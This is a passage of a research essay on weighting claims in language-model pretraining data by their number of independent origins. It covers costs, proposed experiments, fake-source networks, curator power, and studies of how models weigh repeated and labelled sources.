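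A page joins its group if the program matches it to any other copy, so the program may miss a much smaller share of pages than of pairs. But a program that merges groups after a single match will also merge some that are independent. As a safeguard, curators could change a claim's weight only if the conclusion would hold despite a tenfold error in either count. The myth in the example would then keep its ordinary weight, because a tenfold error reverses the result. This rule would prevent many mistakes but would also leave the weight of many myths unchanged.

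Misread documents cause a different problem. If the program judges each document correctly 86.3% of the time, it will mistake about 137 of the myth documents for denials and correctly identify only 35 real denials. If the curator divided the weight of the denials equally among all 172, most of it would go to documents that spread the myth. By my arithmetic, the curator can avoid this problem.

If each origin within the group gets an equal share instead, the misread copies together receive only 3 shares, one for each of their origins. The corrections then have a total weight of about 17 and the myth documents about 6, so the corrections still outweigh the myth by almost 3 to 1.

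The weights in the table make each claim's training frequency proportional to its number of origins, which is more cautious than the evidence warrants. If every origin is independent and right 70% of the time, 12 origins for the correction against 3 for the myth favour the correction by (7/3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1. A curator could aim for those odds, but if the myth's 3 origins were miscounted as 30, the same method would favour the myth by more than 4 million to 1. Proportional weights do less damage when a count is wrong, and when the counts are right, their odds of 4 to 1 are enough to make the correction the more likely answer.

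### Deleting, down-weighting, masking, adding and rewriting

A single weight for a whole document can't reduce how often a model is trained on one claim without equally reducing how often it is trained on the others. Suppose an article about China makes 30 claims, one of which is the myth. Deleting the article also removes the other 29 claims, many of them probably true, and sampling it at 1% of the normal rate has nearly the same effect. If the curator instead gives the article the average weight of its claims, with 0.01 for the myth and 1 for each of the rest, its weight is 0.97, and the myth appears in training almost as often as before.

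A developer can instead change the weight of one sentence in the training loss. The loss for a document becomes

−Σ wₜ ln qₜ,

where qₜ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text at position t, and wₜ is the weight of that piece. Setting wₜ to 0 for the sentence that states the myth masks it, so the model reads the sentence but does not learn to predict it. Setting wₜ to 0.01 keeps a trace of it. The rest of the article counts in full. The program has to find every restatement, however, including headlines and captions. Later sentences that take the myth for granted would also still teach it.

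An experiment on toxic language suggests that small changes within documents can work better than deleting them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues looked for the training text behind a small model's toxic outputs. Dropping the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising selected pieces of text instead, about 2% of the total, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 and kept fluency within the normal range. Myths may be harder to isolate than toxic language because they consist of ordinary words.

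A curator can add corrections without editing existing documents. Outnumbering 1,000 myth documents by 4 to 1 would take 4,000 corrections, or 100 versions of each of the existing 40. These would also be copies, but the curator would make them deliberately to give 12 origins their due weight. They should appear in the same kinds of text as the myth, since a model can learn one continuation for quiz pages and another for encyclopaedias. Putting a warning label beside the myth is riskier, because a model may learn the claim without the negation.

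The curator could also have a language model rewrite the article to remove the myth and the sentences that depend on it, while keeping the article readable. But if one model rewrites millions of documents, its mistakes recur across them and look like widespread agreement. Rewriting also changes the behaviour of the model trained on the text in ways unrelated to truth, as fine-tuning experiments show.

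When a myth appears in otherwise useful documents, reducing the loss weight of the sentence that states it seems like the best first choice. This leaves the text intact and is easy to undo in the next training run. Adding corrections makes more sense when few exist, and deletion makes more sense when a site consists almost entirely of copies.

### An experiment with filtered claims

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing claim-by-claim curation. The researchers fine-tuned chat models with about 7 billion parameters, training the finished models a little further on biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Some of these texts came from Wikipedia and others from the model being trained. The researchers split the model's texts into single claims, removed some of the claims, and had another model merge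 the rest back into prose.

They compared three ways of choosing which claims to keep. The first kept claims at random, and the second kept claims that a Wikipedia text about the subject supported. The third used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether a claim is true. The table shows the percentage of correct claims in answers from Mistral-7B, one of the three models, about subjects that were not in the training data.

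| Training texts | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Model's own, random claims | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Model's own, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Model's own, claims chosen by the probe | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

The random filter selected training data without regard to truth, yet it raised the accuracy of biographies by 24 points, probably in large part because the fine-tuned model gave much shorter answers and declined to answer more often. Checking claims against Wikipedia added another 16 points with answers of about the same length. Without the random filter as a control, the full 40-point gain would have appeared to come from checking claims.

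The probe did best, although the claims it kept were less accurate by Wikipedia's standard than those that Wikipedia supported. Newman and colleagues suspect that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to make things up, and that the probe removes such facts. A probe might well keep a popular myth, however, because the myth is familiar to the model. The number of independent origins would be more useful for removing myths because it does not depend on what the model already believes.

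Newman and colleagues didn't count sources or test for misconceptions. They also worked with finished models and at most a few thousand subjects, so their results are little evidence of how a filter would work in pretraining.

### What it would cost

Claim extraction would be one of the steps that need the most computation. *Peerify* notes that, for its own task, extraction has to process every sentence, whereas a program checks each extracted claim only once. Bai and colleagues report a total of 52,300 GPU-hours (hours on one of the specialised chips that run language models) for the 35.04 million passages from Common Crawl. If every passage had the full 1,024 tokens, the rate was about 686,000 tokens per GPU-hour.

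At that rate, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take about 22 million GPU-hours, or three months on 10,000 GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $44 million. The 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu would take 1.9 million GPU-hours and cost $3.8 million. The real cost could be higher, since some passages were probably shorter. It could also be lower, because the total seems to include sorting the extracted items into general concepts, which this pipeline doesn't need, and because newer chips and models may be faster.

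Small models seem good enough for some of this work. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters split statements into claims for another program to check. The checks averaged 71.4% balanced accuracy, higher than with the other methods compared, some of which used much larger models. The developer could also save money by grouping near-identical pages and extracting claims from only one page in each group. Skipping sentences without factual claims would save less, because 63% of the sentences in Metropolitansky and Larson's sample contained at least one.

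Comparing the claims would also take a lot of computation. Bai and colleagues extracted about 50 facts from each web passage, and at that rate FineWeb would yield roughly 740 billion. Comparing every pair would be infeasible, so a program would have to compare each claim only with the most similar ones, as *What and Whose Knowledge?* does.

### Starting from the model's errors

A developer could use less compute by working only on claims that a trained model gets wrong. Suppose the developer tests the model and finds 10,000 such claims, each of which appears in 1,000 documents of about 1,000 tokens. Extracting claims from those documents would take about 15,000 GPU-hours at Bai and colleagues' rate, less than a thousandth of the GPU-hours needed for all of FineWeb. The developer would first need a search index to find the documents.

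Another way to find them is training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular output. A common method estimates how the output would change if a document's weight in training increased very slightly. The developer could rank documents by their estimated contribution to the model's false answer about the Great Wall, then look for shared origins among the top few thousand.

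Matlin and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues in which influential documents supported an answer without stating it, by making certain names or relations more likely. If the documents that most influence a false answer don't contain the myth, reducing the weight of those that do may not help. Developers could therefore use attribution to find which errors come from repeated claims before spending money on counting the claims' origins.

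Copies may also distort the estimates. When a corpus contains a thousand copies of a claim, removing one hardly changes the model's answer, so each copy may seem unimportant even though together they cause the error. Matlin and colleagues warn that adding up the scores of individual documents does not give their combined effect. They add that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing part of the corpus are different changes, and an estimate for one does not apply to the others. A developer would have to estimate the influence of the whole group of copies, then check the result by training a small model with the group's weight reduced.

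A more basic difficulty with starting from errors is that someone must know the answers are wrong. If a fact-checker has settled a claim, the developer can add the correction and doesn't need to count origins. Counting is most useful for claims that nobody has checked. For these, the developer could look for answers that the model gives confidently but some documents in the corpus deny, and count the origins on both sides. This would find disputed claims without anyone having to know the truth in advance, but it would miss myths that no document in the corpus denies.

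### The missing test

Researchers could test the basic idea with invented facts, which a model could not already know. For each fact, they would write 100 documents that give one version, all derived from a single report, and 100 that give another, derived from 20 separate investigations. The documents would contain the usual traces of copying, such as attributions, borrowed phrases and repeated errors. The version with a single origin would be true in half of the cases, so that the model could not learn a shortcut.

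Documents from 20 investigations will tend to vary more in wording, and that variety alone might make a version easier to learn. The researchers would therefore also need documents with varied wording from one investigation and documents with uniform wording from 20 investigations. Krestnikov similarly changed how errors were structured while keeping their frequency fixed.

With ordinary training, a model would probably give both versions about the same probability. If it preferred the version with 20 origins, it would already be using the signs of independence to some extent. The researchers could then train a second model with weights based on the true number of origins and a third with weights based on the pipeline's estimates. The second model would show whether weighting works when the counts are correct, and the third would show how much of the benefit remains when the pipeline makes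 errors.

A further experiment would use real web text. The researchers would train the same model on four versions of one corpus, with equal numbers of tokens and several runs for each version:

- the natural corpus
- the same corpus after ordinary deduplication
- the corpus weighted by independent support
- the corpus with the same weights assigned at random

In the random version, the researchers should shuffle the weights only among claims that appear in similar numbers of documents. Weighting by independence mostly reduces the weight of very common claims, which might help or hurt regardless of where the claims came from. If the independence-weighted model still does better than the one with shuffled weights, the improvement must come from the information about origins.

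All the models should answer questions about popular misconceptions and about ordinary facts, common and rare. The ordinary facts are needed because a model could make fewer errors about myths simply by becoming less sure of everything, and because weighting could suppress truths that have a single origin. To avoid the effects of mass splitting, the researchers should compare the right answer with all plausible wrong answers together. With 1,000 questions about misconceptions, a drop in the error rate from 30% to 25% would be about 2.5 times the standard error, so a much smaller benchmark could easily miss a useful improvement.

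The test should also measure a model's decisions, not just its answers to direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false documents until they gave the false answer to 96–100% of direct questions. In a game where the models had to use the same facts to choose a card, they made false choices only 2–14 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. A weighting scheme could similarly improve a model's answers without much effect on its decisions.

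The comparison should also hold total compute equal. Matlin and colleagues propose that any method for choosing training data should compete with methods that need less compute, with the same total for each, including the compute used to choose the data. A developer who didn't count origins could use those GPU-hours for more training or for a larger set of corrections, and the independence-weighted model would have to outperform the resulting model.

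## When would weighting by independence mislead?

A pipeline that counted every claim's origins correctly could still make a model less accurate, because some true claims have a single origin and some false ones have thousands. Weighting claims by their number of independent origins would also give propagandists a reason to fake such origins, and give whoever ran the pipeline influence over disputed questions.

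### Truths with a single origin

A country's population figure usually comes from one census, the date of a treaty from one archival document, and the effect of a rare treatment from one large trial. Other sources copy from these. If a curator gave each origin the weight of one page, a census figure repeated on 10,000 pages would count no more than a figure that appears on one. The model would probably recall the census figure less well as a result, as it does other rare facts.

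In August 2026, for example, several news articles repeated figures from one Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* For the study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language web pages through a program that detects AI-written text. Of the pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. The articles repeating these figures included Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*, The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) and ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. The articles add no evidence, but their repetition is no reason to doubt the figures, because Bestvater and colleagues had examined the pages.

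A curator could avoid much of the harm by changing weights only where sources conflict. If nobody disputes the census figure, the 10,000 copies help the model learn it. Where sources conflict, the curator should consider how well placed each origin was to find out the fact. Suppose a census is right 99% of the time about which of two towns is larger, while residents who guess are right 55% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the census multiplies the odds for its answer by 99, while each independent guess multiplies the odds for its own by only about 1.22 (0.55/0.45). It would take 23 guesses for the other town to outweigh the census.

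This works well when a known institution has measured something simple. But if one blogger denies the census figure, the sources conflict, and a curator who then gave each origin one vote would count that blogger's page as much as the other 10,000 pages combined. To prevent this, the program has to recognise which origin had access. Copies can also repeat the details that suggest access. For instance, ChannelNews repeated the number of pages in the Pew study, the archive they came from and the name of the detector.

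The program may also flag conflicts that don't exist. The Next Web's headline gives 10% of the web and ChannelNews' gives one in three new pages, but both figures come from the same study and describe different sets of pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports about 35%, but for websites newly published by mid-2025. A program that matched numbers might count this as a second origin for Pew's 35%. Pew's figure is also narrower than it looks. According to the Pew Research Center's description of its methods, only 10–15% of the pages in a sample carried a publication date, and those were not a random subset.

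Considering access therefore largely answers the objection for plain facts such as populations and dates. When a statistic's meaning depends on how researchers defined it, a curator would often do better to leave the sources' weights unchanged.

### Errors that people reach separately

In 1980, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green reported in *Science* that they had asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. More than half, including many who had taken physics courses, had striking misconceptions. Many thought an object could move in a curve with no external force, although it would move in a straight line. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* compared this to the medieval belief that a moving body carries an "impetus" that gradually runs out.

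Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, asked college students and children aged 4 to 12 to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Preschool and kindergarten children did as well as the college students, while school-aged children were more likely to get it wrong. Children may arrive at the wrong rule on their own as they try to make sense of motion, though they could also learn it from one another.

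Counting origins could make a model worse at such questions. Suppose 1,000 forum users each describe the curved path from their own intuition, while 5,000 textbook pages that go back to 20 origins describe the straight one. The correct answer would then have five times as many pages as the wrong one, but the wrong one would have 50 times as many origins.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain in *Independent Opinions?* how people who never influence one another can still err together. The usual definition of independence holds only the truth fixed, but opinions can have other common causes, such as shared evidence or circumstances. If sunny weather makes jurors lenient, their votes will be correlated even when the defendant's guilt or innocence is held fixed. If several doctors rely on the same pregnancy test and it gives a false negative, they will probably all be wrong.

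Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore hold fixed both the truth and all the common causes, which together they call the problem. Once the problem is fixed, unconnected people form their opinions independently, apart from special cases such as predictions of a bank run that help to cause it. On an easy problem, each person has a probability p of being right, which is above one half. On a hard problem, where the evidence misleads, the probability is 1 − p. Let e be the probability that a problem is easy, and M the probability that the majority is right about an easy one. The majority is then right with probability

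eM + (1 − e)(1 − M).

As the group grows, M approaches 1, so the expression approaches e. A large enough group is nearly certain to get easy problems right and hard ones wrong. The table shows the effect when p is 0.7.

| People | Majority right if every problem is easy | Majority right if 80% are easy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 67% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 80% |

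This greatly weakens the evidence that a count of origins can provide. In the earlier example, 12 independent origins for a correction and 3 for a myth favoured the correction by about 2,050 to 1. If one problem in five is hard, and hard problems are equally common whether the claim is true or false, the odds fall to

(0.8 × 2,050 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2,050) ≈ 4.

A larger group can be less reliable than one person. If 60% of problems are easy, and people are right on 90% of the easy problems and 45% of the hard ones, one person is right 72% of the time and a very large group only about 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes other attempts to prove that even very large groups remain fallible.

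A curator could allow for common causes by assuming that the errors of separate origins are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of sources in the physics example is about 9.9 for the curved path and 6.9 for the straight one. The curved path, which is wrong, loses most of its lead but stays ahead. The curator would also have to give more weight to people who had measured a ball's path than to those who had imagined it. Weighting people by education alone would work poorly, since many of the students who got it wrong had taken physics.

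Independence is therefore not enough for questions on which intuition misleads most people. It would be sensible to have a person check any claim for which the page count and the origin count support opposite conclusions. That would catch the physics example, but it would also flag many ordinary myths and add to the cost.

### Origins that cost almost nothing

One owner can use a language model to reword an article a thousand times and publish the versions on dozens of websites. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports 18 websites, with more than 290,000 posts, that shared an AdSense ID, which identifies who receives the revenue from Google's advertisements. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to a single fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. A program that judged independence by names, web addresses and wording could count these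 sites as 18 independent sources.

Nobody knows how much of the web is fake in this way, but several teams have estimated how much of it is machine-written. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often detectors wrongly flag human writing, and texts known to involve AI to measure how often detectors miss AI use. They corrected their estimate for both kinds of error.

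| Researchers | Sample | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | Two detectors, corrected for errors | About 24% written or edited by AI |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | One detector, uncorrected | 10% with significant signs of AI |
| He and Govindan | English sites archived January–July 2026 | One detector, 15 pages per site | 20.9% mostly machine-written |
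| Dolezal and colleagues | English sites newly published by mid-2025 | One detector, longest paragraph of a page | About 35% written or assisted by AI |

These figures measure different things. New sites contain more AI text than the web as a whole, which still includes many old pages. But that can't explain why Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for pages entirely in English, more than three times Pew's 10%. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same main detector, an open model from Pangram. If that detector catches 72% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, correcting for those errors would raise Pew's figure to only about 13%. The rest of the gap may come from the detector's threshold and the choice of text, since Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

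Visokay and colleagues also had to decide whether their detectors were independent. They considered adding Pangram's commercial detector as a third, but on one benchmark it missed 36% of the texts that the open model had missed and only 4% of those the open model had caught. They left it out because the two shared so many errors that including both would have counted the same evidence twice.

Two website owners who have never met may publish the same error because they asked the same model, and ownership records would not reveal this. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites, though they found no significant evidence that factual accuracy fell as the share of AI text rose.

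The usual signs of independence are easy to fake. A model can vary the wording and invent authors, and a site's owner can put a false date on a page. Old web addresses can also be reused. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blogs on subjects from weather to tattoos. Detecting machine writing is only a partial solution, because an honest investigator may also use AI to write a report. Detection is also getting harder. In September 2026, He and Govindan's method failed to identify any of 67 new sites they had made with Wix's AI website builder. Pangram's commercial detector could identify them, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the open detector.

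Payment accounts are harder to fake because the money has to reach somebody. Of the 2,093 sites with advertising or affiliate IDs in He and Govindan's sample, 12.2% shared one with another site. But an owner can open several accounts, and a propagandist may not need advertising. He and Govindan found 32 sites with no advertisements, which they linked through distinctive shared code.

The date an archive first captured a page is also hard to forge, since the site's owner doesn't control it. A page captured in 2019 cannot be a paraphrase by ChatGPT. Links from established sites are also a useful sign, as is a restricted address such as .edu or .gov. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the most central sites contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. The share is about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses and 29.5% on .com. But a curator who relied on these signs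 would also penalise honest small sites. The least central sites include that of a Swedish rabbit breeder, who may know more about rabbits than a popular magazine's writers do.

Weighting by independence can be worse than doing nothing if the program fails to detect sources that only appear independent. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, cites investigations that found more than 190 websites in the Pravda network and over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Suppose 190 such sites each publish a reworded version of a false story, and 500 newspapers print a news agency's correct report. Without weighting, the correct report outnumbers the false story by 500 pages to 190. If the program counts the newspapers' copies as one source but mistakes every false version for a separate origin, the false story outweighs the correct report by 190 to 1.

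As a defence, the curator could assume that unfamiliar sites depend on one another unless there is good evidence that they don't. With an assumed correlation of 0.9, the 190 sites count as only about 1.1 independent sources, so the news agency's better access can outweigh them. Adding more sites would then gain the propagandist almost nothing. But honest newcomers would also have little weight until they could show that their work was their own, and a well-funded operator could still build a few convincing sources over several years.

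### Who decides what counts as one origin

TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian-language text more strictly than text in other languages. They excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered some Russian text by topic. They argue that on these topics Russian-language pages disproportionately express one state-endorsed view because the law suppresses the alternatives. As far as they know, nobody had used this approach to train a language model before. Their argument is partly about independence, since authors who face punishment for dissent may agree without copying one another.

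Leaving the frequencies alone would not make the corpus neutral. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A developer who keeps such frequencies gives more influence over the model to the governments that publish the most. In *Friend or Foe?* (2026), Kamińska and Klynina tested how open models handle Russian disinformation and found that corpus composition, language coverage and prompt format mattered more than a model's nominal cultural origin.

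But intervening gives the curator considerable power. Suppose a witness correctly reports a massacre and 1,000 pages copy the report, while 50 writers in the country where it happened deny it on a total of 10,000 pages. The witness's account makes up 9% of the pages. If the curator treats the 50 writers as fully independent, the account's share falls to 2%. If the curator thinks that censorship makes the writers' errors correlate at 0.9, the share rises to 47%. The curator may be unable to tell from the pages which correlation is right, so the curator's view of the country largely decides the result. A government could use the same reasoning to count all foreign newspapers as one source because they rely on the same news agencies.

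Automating the decision would not remove the problem. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to judge whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported Russian propaganda narratives. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.73 on this task. Smaller models often mistook a page on the same topic for one that endorsed the narrative. A curator who relied on such models could remove reporting about propaganda along with the propaganda.

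The evidence for an intervention may be disputed. The developers of TildeOpen cite NewsGuard's finding about chatbots and the Pravda network, but the study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review disputes that finding.

Writers can challenge a decision only if they know about it, and a writer whose work was given less weight in a training corpus would probably never find out. By contrast, Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing publicly placed its winning story under review, after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI and can say so publicly.

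Developers could reduce this problem by publishing which sources they treat as dependent and why, and by lowering weights instead of deleting text, so that others can test different choices. These steps seem enough to justify acting against a network with documented common control, such as Pravda. They are a weaker defence of filtering a whole topic, because the curator must then judge how censorship has affected many different writers. When people disagree about values rather than facts, no source has better access to the answer than another, so counting independent sources gives a curator no reason to change how often each view appears in the data.

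## Can a model be taught to weigh sources itself?

A developer could leave the repeated text in the corpus at full weight and teach the model to discount it. No program would have to decide in advance which pages should count for less. But the model would need information about where each claim came from, how reliable that source is, and whether the source took the claim from another one. Models in experiments have learned something about which sources are reliable, but no experiment so far has shown a model learning which sources depend on one another.

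Researchers have studied whether models can weigh sources, both in prompts and in training. A prompt can contain conflicting texts side by side, as when a chatbot retrieves several pages from a web search. In training, a model processes the texts separately, often billions of words apart, and can compare them only through what it has retained.

### Which sources models favour in a prompt

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things. The two tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the values. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source, which could be a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media account. They showed every pair in both orders, since models often favour an answer just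 because of its position.

The researchers measured preference by how much the source names changed the model's answer:

preference = P(answer A, with source names) − P(answer A, without them).

If a model gives an answer a probability of 50% when the sources are unnamed and 65% when they are named, its preference for that answer's source is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without names removes any preference the model has for the answer itself.

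All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over private persons and social media accounts, and government agencies ranked first overall. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

### Separating repetition from agreement

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could override these preferences. They paired a table from a government agency with a conflicting table from social media, and presented the social media table in three ways. The table below shows how much each presentation changed the models' preference on average, compared with showing the two conflicting tables once each, with one source per table.

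| Social media side of the prompt | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 |
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 |
| The table once, naming two accounts | 6.2 |

When the prompt showed the social media table twice, every model favoured it over the government's. It made little difference whether the copies came from two accounts or one. When the table appeared once with two accounts named above it, the models still favoured the government's.

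An ordinary test of whether models follow the majority would compare one table with two tables from two accounts, which can't separate the effect of more sources from the effect of more text. Repeating one account's table adds text without adding a source, while naming a second account on a single table adds a source with hardly any text. The repetition had nearly five times the effect of the second name, though it would have had no effect if models counted sources.

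The 6.2 points are harder to judge because, when two accounts publish identical tables, one may well have copied the other, in which case the second deserves little weight. The prompts gave no information about how either account had obtained its figures, and no condition described two accounts that had investigated separately. The experiment therefore separates repetition from agreement, but it can't show whether models would give independent agreement more weight than copied agreement.

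The models also had to answer without reasoning step by step. A model that first listed the sources might detect that one account appeared twice.

### Training a model to ignore repeats

Asking the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice.

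They kept the original model unchanged as a teacher and trained a copy of it, the student, to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeat, student with repeat).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. The first term keeps the student's existing source preferences, and the second penalises the student when a repeated table changes its answer. The researchers trained the student on conflicts between newspapers and private persons and tested it on government agencies and social media accounts. In the test they also prompted the model to consider the sources' credibility.

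When an unattributed table appeared twice and a conflicting table from a government agency appeared once, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. Without repetition, the preference for the government table fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the student kept 72.5% of it. In conflicts between government and social media sources, the effect of repetition fell 78.3%, from 33.2 points to 7.2.

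Encouragingly, this carried over to kinds of source the student had not trained on. But the researchers tried it on only one small model, and the repeated tables were identical. They acknowledge that a program could have removed the repeats before the model read them. Real pages repeat claims in different words, and nobody knows whether the training would help with those.

The student also learned only that a repeat should never change the answer. That is right when one account posts a table twice, but wrong when two laboratories get the same result. After training, the student treated two tables from two accounts more like one table that named both accounts. If it did the same with separate investigations, it would ignore real evidence. To teach the difference, the training data would have to include agreement that deserves more weight as well as agreement that doesn't.

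### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

Models don't always use what they have learned about sources. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. An encyclopaedia article might give a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story recalls $9.5 billion. The tested models received a web address with each document and were told to discard untrustworthy sources.

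When a reliable and an unreliable document disagreed, the models did fairly well, and the top reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did best. When the only relevant document was a short story or an anonymous rant, the correct answer was "I don't know". Every model got this wrong more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the unreliable figure almost every time. Yet all of them could identify the better sources when asked directly.

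Larger models in the same family didn't reliably do better. The strongest models in the test, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so current ones may have improved. The failure matters most in data voids, where a model has no better source for comparison.

Models also differ in how they respond to repetition. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) asked four small models to act as social media users. Each model read five feeds of four posts each, and one statement appeared in all five. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated a statement when they had seen it repeatedly.

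| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

In a study by Bouleimen and colleagues, repetition raised Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings by about one point on a seven-point scale, while GPT-5-nano's showed no significant change. They conclude that only Gemma clearly shows the illusory truth effect, the human tendency to find a repeated claim more believable. They attribute Qwen's result to general familiarity, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. This distinction matters little to someone worried about false claims, since both models rated claims as more true after repetition.

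Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings hardly changed either, although it was also among the 13 models that favoured a repeated table. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two conflicting values, whereas Bouleimen and colleagues had them rate a single statement. The instruction to act as a social media user may also have led some models to imitate human credulity. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that passes one test of repetition will pass another.

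### Placing the source before the text

A fix for prompts would help a chatbot that searches the web, but it wouldn't change what the model has already learned from its corpus. To influence that learning, a developer could use metadata conditioning, which means telling the model during pretraining where each document came from.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the address of each document's website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The model received the address as input but was not trained to predict it. Since users don't normally put an address before a question, the researchers left out the addresses for the last 10% of training, which they call the cooldown.

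They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and tested them on ten tasks, with five worked examples before each question.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| No addresses, 50% more text | 56.7 |
| Addresses throughout, no cooldown | 50.3 |
| Addresses, then cooldown | 56.7 |

Adding addresses thus helped about as much as training on 50% more text, but only with the cooldown. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tasks, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. This is weak evidence that addresses reduce misconceptions, because the researchers trained each model only once and the rise is only about 1.4 times the standard error of a difference between two separate samples of 817 questions. Training on more text without addresses raised the score nearly as much, to 37.8%.

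To see what an address can do about a popular myth, suppose that a corpus has 100 pages about whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Ninety are on trivia sites, which say "visible" 95% of the time, and ten are on astronomy sites, which say it 5% of the time. A model that knows the address can learn both rates. Without an address, a model that matches the corpus gives "visible" the probability

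0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

The trivia sites still dominate because they have more pages. Metadata conditioning separates the sources in the model but doesn't reduce the influence of the common ones when a question has no web address attached. The cooldown trains the model on text without addresses.

Putting an astronomy site's address before the question would lower the probability of "visible" in this example to 0.05. Gao and colleagues found that addresses can steer a model this way. Their model scored 54.7% on a test of everyday knowledge without an address, 60.9% with the address of a children's trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped. But someone has to choose the address, and to choose an astronomy site they must already have decided which source to trust.

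### Why scrambled addresses work

Gao and colleagues also replaced each address with a random string, so that every page from en.wikipedia.org might carry the label 7dsjuj3a-olp0. The average score was still 56.7%. With labels that gave a document's topic, such as "technology leader biography", it was 56.6%. The benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model which documents belong together, and doesn't require a recognisable name with a good reputation.

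A model might still learn to rely more on pages with a particular random label if those pages usually agree with the rest of the corpus. Gao and colleagues consider this possible, but they also suggest that the model may only organise the corpus better, without learning anything about quality. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Website labels group pages by publisher, so copies of one agency report appear under many labels. Since random labels work, a curator could give the same label to all pages that share an origin. This is only a proposal, and it would require the same copy detection as weighting the corpus. The copies would still outnumber other pages during the cooldown unless the developer also reduced their weight.

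### When source labels make a model worse

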